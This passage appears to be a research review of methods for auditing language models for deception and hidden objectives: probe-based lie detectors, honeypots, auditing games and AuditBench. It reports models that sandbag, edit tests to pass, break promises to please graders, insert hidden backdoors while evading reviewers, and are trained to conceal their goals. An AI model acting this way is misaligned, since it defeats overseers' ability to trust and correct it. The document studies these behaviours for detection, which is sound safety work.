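A detector's scores can also reverse on unfamiliar material. EleutherAI found that each of five linear probes gave significantly higher lie scores to honest answers than to lies on at least one dataset unlike its training data. Experimenters can't correct this by moving the threshold, and they need some confirmed lies of the kind being tested to detect the reversal.

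### A failed detector or a missing belief

When a detector doesn't flag a denial that experimenters have labelled a lie, either the detector missed the belief or the model didn't hold it. Experimenters need other evidence to tell which, as two of the organisms show.

The Bird Labs model gives free customers the same denials as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free customers, which is about its false-positive rate. The model never recommended Bird Labs to free customers, which suggests that it has no hidden goal with them, so the probe was probably correct not to flag these denials. A judge model that had been told about the goal nevertheless classified them as lies. Under those labels, the probe would have appeared to miss 98% of them.

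The AUROC of 0.745 for answers to free customers is harder to explain. If the model believed nothing false about itself in either group of these answers, its denials about Bird Labs should score no higher than its other denials, and the AUROC should be about 0.5. Questions about promoting a company might produce higher scores whatever the model believes, or some trace of the goal might remain. Asking the unmodified Qwen model the same questions would help to separate these explanations. If the AUROC were still about 0.745, the questions would be the cause.

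The Maths Sandbagger is a more difficult case, because it does underperform and writes in its reasoning that it is doing so. The activation oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues used as a second way of reading its activations also did worst on this organism, catching 6% of its lies compared with 13% to 99% for the others. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example. The oracle's result fits this suggestion, as does the rise in the probe's AUROC from 63% to 93% once the conversation contains an example.

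However, an example raised the AUROC for all eight organisms, including some whose belief nobody doubts. The AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for Hallucinates Citations and from 0.81 to 0.93 for the female Gender Secret model. Examples may make an existing belief easier to read instead of creating a new one. The oracle (AUROC 0.80) and the self-report (0.72) also did better than the probe did without an example, so the activations carried some information that the probe missed, though that information could have been about the topic.

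Experimenters could test these explanations by letting the organism make a deliberate mistake in maths and then asking it about a goal it doesn't have, such as inventing citations. If the probe flagged this honest denial too, it would be reacting to the mistake. They could also show the organism another model's mistake and ask whether it makes such mistakes itself. Until someone runs tests like these, the Maths Sandbagger is poor evidence for or against the probe.

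### How many alarms would be correct

The tests use similar numbers of lies and honest denials, but lies may be much rarer in practice. Suppose a detector catches 94% of false denials and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, and that 1 denial in 100 is false. Among 10,000 denials:

- 100 are false, and the detector flags 94 of them.
- 9,900 are true, and the detector flags 198 of them.
- Of the 292 alarms, 94 are correct, or about 32%.

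The result depends heavily on how common lies are and on how many of them the detector catches.

| Share of denials that are false | Lies caught | Correct alarms per 10,000 denials | False alarms per 10,000 denials | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 4,700 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 94% | 94 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 9.4 | 199.8 | 4% |

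If 1 denial in 100 is false, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, with no loss in detection, for 90% of alarms to be correct. Existing tests are too small to measure a rate that low. The Bird Labs comparison had 434 honest denials, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.23%. Many of those denials were repeated answers to the same questions, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

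Whether this is good enough depends on the use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditors, and a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope far beyond current methods. A detector with 94% recall could fulfill the weak hope, because it would narrow 10,000 denials to 292 for investigators to examine, including all but six of the lies.

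To estimate how often a detector would clear a dishonest model, experimenters need many organisms with different goals, and eight is a small sample. Questioning one model 10,000 times doesn't provide 10,000 independent tests, because a detector that can't read that model's hidden goal may miss it every time.

### Harmful conduct that the model believes is right

A perfect lie detector would still pass a model that does harm while believing it is doing good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) calls a model a Liar if it knows its conduct is harmful and a Fanatic if it considers the same conduct virtuous. In a toy experiment on small models, Haralambiev trained a Liar and a Fanatic to give hostile answers to questions about losing weight. Only the Fanatic learned to justify the hostility as protecting the user. In the Mistral 7B versions, 97.4% of the Liar's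 answers to such questions were hostile, as were 94.9% of the Fanatic's.

Just before the models began to answer, probes on the middle layers classified the Liar as deceptive 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. After the Fanatic had written its justification, the rates were 100% for the Liar and 0% for the Fanatic.

The experiment is weak evidence that the Fanatic held the belief. Probes on the middle layers also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time, and probes on some earlier layers flagged it 83% of the time. After the Fanatic wrote its own justification, its average score was 10.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty. A score so far above 1 suggests that the probe was reading unfamiliar activations rather than unusual sincerity. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a similar one written by hand,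 the probe flagged it every time. If a stable belief had caused the difference, the exact wording should have mattered less.

He also proves that no efficient probe can predict harmful behaviour better than chance if the rule that triggers it is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The trigger in the experiment was just a question about weight, so the proof doesn't explain its results. No one knows whether ordinary training would ever produce such a complex trigger.

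The point about sincere harm follows from the definition of a lie, so it doesn't depend on the experiment. A model isn't lying if it believes an unsafe valve is safe and tells the operator so. It also passes the full belief-relative check, because giving that advice was the best action under its belief.

The full check can still catch some fanatics that a lie detector would miss. Suppose a hostile model expects its users to suffer and thinks they deserve it. The model isn't lying, but the check scores its action by the users' interests, not the model's values, so the model has a large belief-action gap. Another model believes that hostility will improve users' health by driving them away from harmful diets. Under that belief, hostility may be the best action for the users, so the model passes the check. To catch this second model, experimenters have to test whether its beliefs are true.

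## Testing the check on actions other than statements

To score a choice, a plan or a piece of code, experimenters have to state what each outcome is worth to the principal and show that the implanted belief changes which action is best. Assuming that the principal wants honesty is not enough to score these actions.

It is easy to build a decision that fails the second condition. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. One of their example prompts gives the model these payoffs:

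| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Model plays B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

B pays more whatever the opponent does, so no belief about the opponent's next move affects the best choice. This round could show that a player was careless, but not whether a belief guided the player's choice.

For code, experimenters also have to decide which features of the program matter to the principal. For a plan, they have to assume something about how the model will continue, because the value of the first step depends on the later steps.

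### Contrastive belief updates

Højmark and colleagues test a model's motives without decoding its beliefs, by comparing copies with opposite implanted beliefs.

Besides the promise-keeping experiment described earlier, the team studied three choices of coding style: building a list in one line or with a loop, using single or double quotes, and handling errors or letting the program stop. Neither option in each pair is more correct, so a model has little reason to change its style except to please someone. The documents assigned opposite preferences to two of four authorities: the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The team included EU law as a control, expecting it to have little effect.

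For the grader and users, the measure is:

contrastive gap = rate of one-line lists when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate when these preferences are reversed

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two authorities' preferences conflict so that the model can't infer one from the other, the way it did in the earlier EU law example.

The team first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured its intended authority in every comparison. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

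The team attributes this to a weakly trained model, and notes that training had moved it towards users on all four sets. Weak training is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader. However, in 54 separate test decisions before SDF, the user-pleasing model sided with its intended authority 72% of the time, about as often as the other two models (67% and 70%). The method may have missed a real preference.

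They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps in comparisons without the grader changed much less. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and the promise-keeping task. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was 17%.

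Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the gap in the grader's favour for one-line lists, averaged over the three opposing authorities, was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The synthetic documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these results suggest the models had learned a broader tendency to please the grader.

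### Turning the result into a belief-action gap

In the promise-keeping task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader favoured completion and leadership favoured honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed.

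The team usually reports such differences in log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to those limits. The odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13 = 6.7 in the first copy and 0.09/0.91 = 0.099 in the second. Their natural logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, so the gap is about 4.2. The gap for the early checkpoint, where the rates were 40% and 24%, is about 0.75.

A belief-relative check also needs a principal. Suppose the principal is OpenAI's leadership, and an action is worth 1 if it matches leadership's preference and 0 otherwise. If each copy fully believes its documents, every action against leadership's preference has a gap of 1.

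| Checkpoint | Mean gap when leadership prefers honesty | Mean gap when leadership prefers completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Late | 0.87 | 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 | 0.89 |

The average equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates of promise-breaking. It would be 0 for a model that always followed leadership, 1 for one that always followed the grader, and 0.5 for one that ignored both. A model that kept every promise out of habit would have a gap of 0 in the first column and 1 in the second, so experimenters need both copies to tell habit from loyalty.

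These figures depend on the choice of principal. If the principal were the supervisor, who presumably wants the promise kept in both cases, the late checkpoint's mean gaps would be 0.87 and 0.09. The figures also depend on how firmly the model holds the belief. If it were only 90% sure of leadership's preference, each wrong action would have a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the late checkpoint's average gap would fall from 0.89 to 0.71.

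### Whether the models had the beliefs in mind

Later checkpoints might have followed the grader more often for reasons unrelated to their motives. Højmark and colleagues tested several alternatives:

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints learned the documents better | Ask every checkpoint directly about the preferences | All four recalled them well |
| Later checkpoints thought of the preferences more often | Keep only responses whose reasoning recalls a preference correctly | The increase remained, but few early responses qualified |
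| Later checkpoints reasoned for longer | Compare responses of similar length | The increase remained |
| The models suspected that the beliefs had been planted | Search about 80,000 responses for doubts, including those of the other models | One clear case, in a cheating model |
| The selection of documents affected the result | Retrain gpt-oss-20b five times on overlapping selections | Rates of one-line lists stayed between 82% and 86% |

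The second control matters most to a belief-relative check, but it is the weakest. On each of ten sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses passed the filter, and a response could pass by recalling only the grader's preference. On the four sets where the team counted mentions of each authority, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned anyone but the grader. The filter therefore doesn't show that the models knew, when they chose, that they were acting against the other authority's wishes. In one published response, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken promises as failures, then broke its promise to please the grader. But the team selected that example, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

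The problem of models that can state an implanted fact but don't use it in tasks also affected these results. In the promise-keeping task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the implanted preferences about error handling in about 1% of its responses, and it almost never wrote code to handle errors, whichever authority wanted it. So the lack of a gap there is poor evidence that the model doesn't care about the grader. The team accepts that when the method finds nothing in a new model, the training setup could be the cause.

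Direct questions can also make a belief look weaker than it is. After learning that EU law prefers one-line lists and leadership prefers loops, the leadership-pleasing model stated EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time, while a copy trained on the EU documents alone was correct every time. In 18% of 312 answers examined from the original copy, the model recalled both preferences, reasoned about what leadership would want, and then gave leadership's preference as the answer.

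### Honeypots

A honeypot is a situation designed to make a misaligned system reveal its misalignment. Wang and colleagues built one from an implanted belief. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to write the code users asked for, but to hide a security flaw (a backdoor) in it. In a second, harmless prompt, they asked only for helpful code.

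With the malicious prompt, the model almost always tried to insert a backdoor. After the training, it sometimes also added an "ignore" comment, which would show an investigator where to look.

A honeypot uses a belief differently from the valve example, where believing that the valve is safe changes what a loyal system should do. The belief about reviewers gives a loyal programmer no reason to add a comment, but it gives a saboteur a way to avoid detection. A single comment is still weak evidence of sabotage, since an honest programmer might also add one to mark messy code. Experimenters would need to know how often loyal models with the same belief add such comments.

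The model acted on the claim even though it didn't accept it on reflection. When Wang and colleagues showed it the true and false accounts together and asked which was more likely, it almost never chose the implanted one. A test that relied on that question would have rejected a belief that affected the model's behaviour. Stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments, so SDF wasn't necessary. The team suggests that SDF may be more useful when a model would disbelieve the prompt. The prompt also supplied the malicious goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a honeypot would catch a model that had developed such a goal in training and learned to hide it.

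### Scoring each move in a game

Games have stated payoffs, and in small games a program can calculate what a player should believe. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) used this to score about 1.2 million decisions by three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, against four opponents. After each move, the researchers asked the model in a separate request for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding, without showing it the move it had chosen.

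Kuhn poker, one of the five games, shows how the scoring works. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Suppose the model holds the queen and the opponent bets one chip. Calling risks one chip to win the three in the pot. If the model believes with probability p that the opponent has the jack, its expected gain from calling rather than folding is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 chips, so it should call if p is above 0.25.

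If the model says p is 0.5 and folds, its move is not a best response to its stated belief. The stated belief may also be wrong. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the opponent bets with a jack a third as often as with a king, so the correct p is 0.25. The researchers measure the error in the stated belief by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and correct probabilities. Here it is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. At the correct belief, calling and folding are equally good, so folding fails the test against the stated belief but passes the test against the correct one. For moves that don't end the game, the researchers assume near-equilibrium play afterwards.

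The models' stated beliefs differed from the correct ones by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. Giving every possibility equal probability would have led to a larger error, about 0.35, but never updating the starting belief would have led to a smaller error than the models'. Their moves were best responses to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves.

Some of these matches are weak evidence about belief, because a model that makes the same move in every situation will sometimes agree with its stated belief by luck. The model never varied its move in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium move depended on the situation. Kingston and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations where the model's move varied in most situations. The rate of best responses in those combinations was 19 percentage points above chance for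 Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

A mismatch could mean that the model ignored its stated belief or that it acted on a different, unstated one. The two prompts also differed, since the one about beliefs described an opponent that couldn't be exploited and the one about moves didn't describe the opponent's skill. The team plans to repeat the test with matching prompts.

Sobotka and colleagues used probes to estimate models' beliefs instead of asking the models to report them. In games played by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, the probes were usually more accurate than the models' reports. Choosing the best action under the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. But the team trained the probes to predict the true hidden facts, so the probes may have decoded information that the models weren't using as a belief. Editing activations to change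 the decoded belief had only a weak effect on the models' moves.

### Three explanations of a mismatch

Suppose a model trained to believe that Tarvold valves are safe leaves some of them shut when opening them would be best for the operator. The belief may not have been active when the model chose, the model may have reasoned badly from it, or the model may have been serving another goal. Three changes to the same decision can help to separate these explanations:

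- A reminder states in the prompt that Tarvold valves are safe.
- Worked values give the expected value of each action to the operator.
- Removing the conflict makes the suspected rival goal favour opening the valve too.

The table shows how often the model might wait in 100 decisions. The numbers are illustrative.

| Cause of the mismatch | Original decision | Reminder | Worked values | Conflict removed |
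|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief not active | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Bad reasoning | 40 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Another goal | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 |

The reminder isolates an inactive belief, but it may also make the model suspect a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the authorities' preferences in the prompt instead of implanting them, the o3 checkpoints often ignored those preferences unless told to think about them. In a few responses, the model identified the conflict as a test and chose against the grader for that reason. The prompts still revealed a leaning towards the grader, but not that it grew during training. Asking an unrelated question about the valves earlier in the same conversation would be a less obvious reminder. Smith and colleagues suggest that whether a belief varies with context depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. A simple proposition that applies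 in every test setting may therefore need fewer reminders.

To test the check on bad reasoning, experimenters can also use decisions where one action is better whatever the model believes. In the example game from Sobotka and colleagues, the prompt's history shows the model choosing A in two earlier rounds, although B always has the higher payoff. The prompt also says that players may adapt, so the model could have been trying to influence its opponent. A single-round version would rule that out. The team found that models tended to favour particular action letters. Swapping the labels would reveal this bias. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt didn't consistently improve the models' payoffs, which suggests that inactive beliefs were not the only problem.

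If a model is pursuing another goal, its errors should favour someone. Contrastive SDF tests this by reversing the rival's preference while keeping the task the same. Poor reasoning alone doesn't explain why the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise so much more often when the grader wanted completion. But a model could also follow the grader because it had forgotten what its principal (leadership) wanted, so experimenters should remind it of this when they reverse the rival's preference.

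### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have combined implanting a belief in a model, decoding that belief, and scoring the same model's choices by a principal's utility. The closest studies each include only some of these steps.

| Study | Belief implanted | Belief decoded from activations | Values used to score choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | Yes | No | None; they measured which authority the model followed |
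| Sutradhar and Roger | Yes | Only signs that the model considers the fact false | None |
| Sobotka and colleagues | No | Yes | The player's own payoffs |
| Kingston and colleagues | No | No; they asked the model | The player's own payoffs |
| Okcu and colleagues | No | Yes | Mainly values inferred from the model's moves |

Experimenters could carry out all three steps in one experiment with the four Tarvold models described earlier, which combine two beliefs with disloyalty on different shifts. The decoder would read each model's belief just before the model chose whether to open a valve, and experimenters would score the choice under both the decoded and the confirmed belief.

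## Testing auditors who do not know what was planted

A decoder asked whether a model believes that Tarvold valves are safe only has to supply a probability, because the question already names the belief. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has to discover that valves matter, find the belief about them that affects the model's choices, and then judge whether the model acted against that belief.

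An auditor who runs a decoder on a long list of possible beliefs will get mostly false leads, just as most of a lie detector's alarms are false when lies are rare. All of the leads will be false if the planted belief isn't on the list.

Auditing games test this kind of search. One team plants a property in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Most games have planted a habit or a goal, but the best-known one also planted a belief.

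### A model that exploits its reward model

Marks and colleagues described that game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers train to score responses automatically by imitating human ratings. If a reward model makes systematic mistakes, a language model can learn to write responses that score well but that users don't like.

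Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. Belief. They trained it on the original game's synthetic documents, which describe 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, an Oxford study found that reward models favour such things as unnecessary film recommendations and country populations in parentheses, although users don't.
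2. Conduct. They sampled several responses to each of many ordinary prompts and counted the biases that each response exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest. This stage used 46 biases and left out every example that involved five others. Marks and colleagues had used reinforcement learning here.
3. Concealment. They trained the model to prefer answers that hid its objective under questioning. The documents had already given it a reason to do so, since one of the biases is that reward models punish responses that admit to flaws in training.

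To test whether the model had learned a general objective, the team wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five used in training and five held out. The second stage made the model exploit both groups more often, and the concealment training didn't undo this. The model had read about the held-out biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them, so a general aim of pleasing reward models, combined with beliefs from the documents, can explain the increase more easily than a set of memorized habits can.

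### What the check would have to report

Experimenters know this model's beliefs separately from its goal because the documents planted the beliefs, while a different stage of training, preference training, strengthened the goal. One belief is about what reward models favour and the other is about what users want, and a belief-relative check has to treat them differently.

Another bias is a preference for adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Suppose a user values the version of a recipe they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. If the model believes with probability 0.1 that the user would prefer the chocolate version, adding chocolate has a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the probability were 0.9, adding chocolate would have no gap.

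The verdict depends on what the model believes about the user. Its belief about reward models helps explain why it adds chocolate but doesn't affect the verdict. An auditor who reports only that the model thinks reward models like chocolate has found a likely motive but hasn't shown that the model acted against the user's interests.

There is some evidence that the model held the second belief too. Sheshadri and colleagues published an answer from before the concealment training in which the model said that the biases "do not reflect actual human preferences" and cited the invented study. After the training, it defended the same habits as helpful. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how firmly the model believed that users disliked each habit.

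Experimenters could test the check by training a second model on documents in which users share the reward models' tastes. Both models might add chocolate, but only the first should fail the check.

### How auditors did on the hidden objective

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to draw out the objective, and applying sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret.

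A team that searches the training data can read the planted belief in the documents without decoding anything from the model. This is a legitimate way to audit a model, but it provides little evidence about how well decoders work, and it may fail when no document states the belief.

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on AI agents that can replay a game from the beginning. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success again depended mainly on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be too favourable.

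Anthropic built two other agents. One received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it, and in 88% of runs the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched for any concerning behaviour and found seven of ten that researchers had planted, but a person had to review many transcripts to pick them out. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, though the agent that was told what to look for had the highest rate.

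Two later methods don't need the training documents. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a finetuned model and its original gave to every possible next token in unrelated text, then listed the tokens whose scores had risen most often. On models with planted biases, these tokens pointed to about a third of the biases. An auditor who saw "chocolate" in such a list would know to investigate chocolate, but not whether the model thinks users like it.

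In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes the rebuilt model review its own response as a separate, honest persona. None of the adapter's training examples contained the planted biases. The persona flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. The ordinary Llama model, which had no information about the biases, still flagged 46.1% of the biased responses and cleared 98.3% of the others.

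In its reviews, the persona often named the belief behind a response, as in "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". But the accuracy figures cover only the flags, not whether the persona named the right belief. The team also tried two to four wordings of the request for each version and reported the best result, but an auditor without labelled responses couldn't tell which wording worked best.

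### AuditBench

A single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular setting, such as a preference for Russia's interests that appears in policy discussions. The team made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it:

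| Stage | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which show the behaviour | 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour |
| Concealment | Imitating answers from which the team had removed confessions | Learning from both edited answers and confessions, with the confessions as examples to avoid (a method called KTO) |

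An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the team added one tool at a time, with 16 runs for each combination of tool and model.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that the agent started | 34.5% to 35.0% |
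| The same three tools, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Editing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The results also depended on how the team had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation, compared with 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Tools that read or edit activations raised the success rate on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on both groups of KTO models. Planting a belief with synthetic documents may therefore produce unusually easy targets.

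### Why good tools did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one of these tests, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well by themselves but didn't help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap. Much of the gap may come from blinding the agent, because recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence.

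For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The agent also used tools badly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. With Petri's summaries, it identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified the animal welfare models in only 37 runs, down from 60. Models edited to be more honest often reported problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

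Auditors can sometimes check a suspicion without knowing what triggers the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it more easily. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of an adapter's weights brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The method requires a list of suspicions and separate training runs for each one.

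### Whether the AuditBench models know what they do

AuditBench plants behaviours, so its success rates don't measure how well an auditor can find a belief. A belief-relative check would also need evidence that the models know about their planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of responses to test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts, so many of the transcript-trained models may not know about their behaviours.

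Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found further evidence that the document models know about their habits. They trained the ordinary Llama model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests, then asked this student model about its goals. With the most direct prompt, the AuditBench models confessed 22% of the time on average, and their students confessed 65% of the time, counting each student's most revealing checkpoint. In a separate version of the experiment, removing training examples that openly showed the habit made no significant difference, so the students probably didn't learn about it just by seeing it.

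The confessions also helped an auditor that didn't know the behaviour. Given three answers, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the original models. The gains were much smaller for the KTO models, which Prasanna and colleagues suspect had lost much of their awareness of the behaviour.

### Games that include clean models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and Taylor and Bloom point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the hidden-objective game had no benign models either. An auditor who always reports a problem is not penalised in such a game. Including clean models makes that strategy fail, but clean models can also produce false evidence of a planted behaviour. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated their experiment with a teacher that had no planted behaviour, the student still gave answers that matched the emotional-bonding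 behaviour up to 16.5% of the time.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by underperforming on tests, and three were clean. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each clean model and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

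The first result shows that the auditors could be confidently wrong about clean models. It doesn't prove that they were worse than chance, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time.

Taylor and Bloom think their sandbagging models probably don't see themselves as sandbagging, although probes found signs of deception in one of the two. A model that believed its wrong answers would pass a belief-relative check, even though these auditors should flag it. The game therefore tests whether auditors can detect a model's conduct, but doesn't establish how well they can identify its beliefs or judge its actions against them.

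Auditors did much better against models that didn't hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher reviewing the results identified all five models within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts left that evidence out.

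The benign models in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well as the released models, auditors could have told the two groups apart by average scores alone. Benign models that behave too well make a game easy for reasons unrelated to the planted property.

### Rules for a fair game

A blind test of a belief-relative check could use the Tarvold models, with a referee who knows how the planting team made each one. Six rules would make the result easier to interpret:

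1. Prove the belief first. Before the game, the planting team gives the referee the proposition and its evidence that the model holds it and uses it in decisions. The evidence can't come only from the methods that the auditors will use, or the proof is circular. In the sandbagging game, a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher when given a password. That proves a hidden ability but not a belief.
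2. Include clean models with similar training. Some should hold the same belief and act loyally on it, and others should have read only neutral documents. The planting team should also look for accidental clues. In AuditBench, an error in the training data made some KTO models continue past their own answer and write the user's next message. The team had to correct the data, retrain the models and repeat its experiments.
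3. Fix the access and the budget. The rules should state whether auditors get the weights, the original model or the training data, whether they may train the target, and how many queries and hours they have. Results from different levels of access need separate reports.
4. Use propositions that the auditors can't have seen. AuditBench is now public. An auditor who knew its 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, which is more often than the agent did with any tool.
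5. Set a false-alarm budget. The auditors might be allowed to fail at most 5% of clean models. To show with 95% confidence that their true rate is below 5%, they would have to clear 59 clean models without a mistake. A game with three clean models can't come close, so most of the testing will probably fall to automated auditors.
6. Score the belief and the verdict separately. For each model, the auditors name the belief that mattered, say whether the model thinks it true or false, and then pass or fail the conduct.

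The last rule needs targets whose conduct doesn't reveal the verdict. With the original valve payoffs, these four would work:

| Target | Conduct | Belief to report | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal, trained to believe the valves are safe | waits | valves are safe | fail |
| Loyal, trained to believe the valves are unsafe | waits | valves are unsafe | pass |
| Loyal, wrongly believes the valves are safe | opens an unsafe valve | valves are safe | pass |
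| Loyal, trained on neutral documents | waits | none planted | pass |

Suppose a game has 20 disloyal models and 60 clean ones. The auditors fail 15 of the disloyal models and two of the clean ones, but name the right belief for only nine of the 15. They have caught 75% of the disloyal models, with a measured false-alarm rate of 3.3%, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. They reached the right verdict and identified the belief that justifies it for only 45% of the disloyal models. In the other six cases they failed, they may have noticed something odd about the model without identifying its belief.

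## Judging how far a result carries to other models

Experimenters planted beliefs in the Tarvold models with a narrow set of documents, after the models had finished their ordinary training. A decoder that passes the test on these models can read beliefs planted this way. But most of a model's beliefs form over long training on varied text, and its goals may come from later training that rewards some outputs over others. If the network represents these beliefs and goals differently from planted beliefs, the decoder could miss them.

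Cooney and colleagues accept that their model organisms may have this weakness, but nobody can check this directly without a collection of capable, misaligned models whose beliefs are known. Researchers have instead implanted the same behaviour in different ways, studied models not built for testing, and tried detectors on new kinds of lie.

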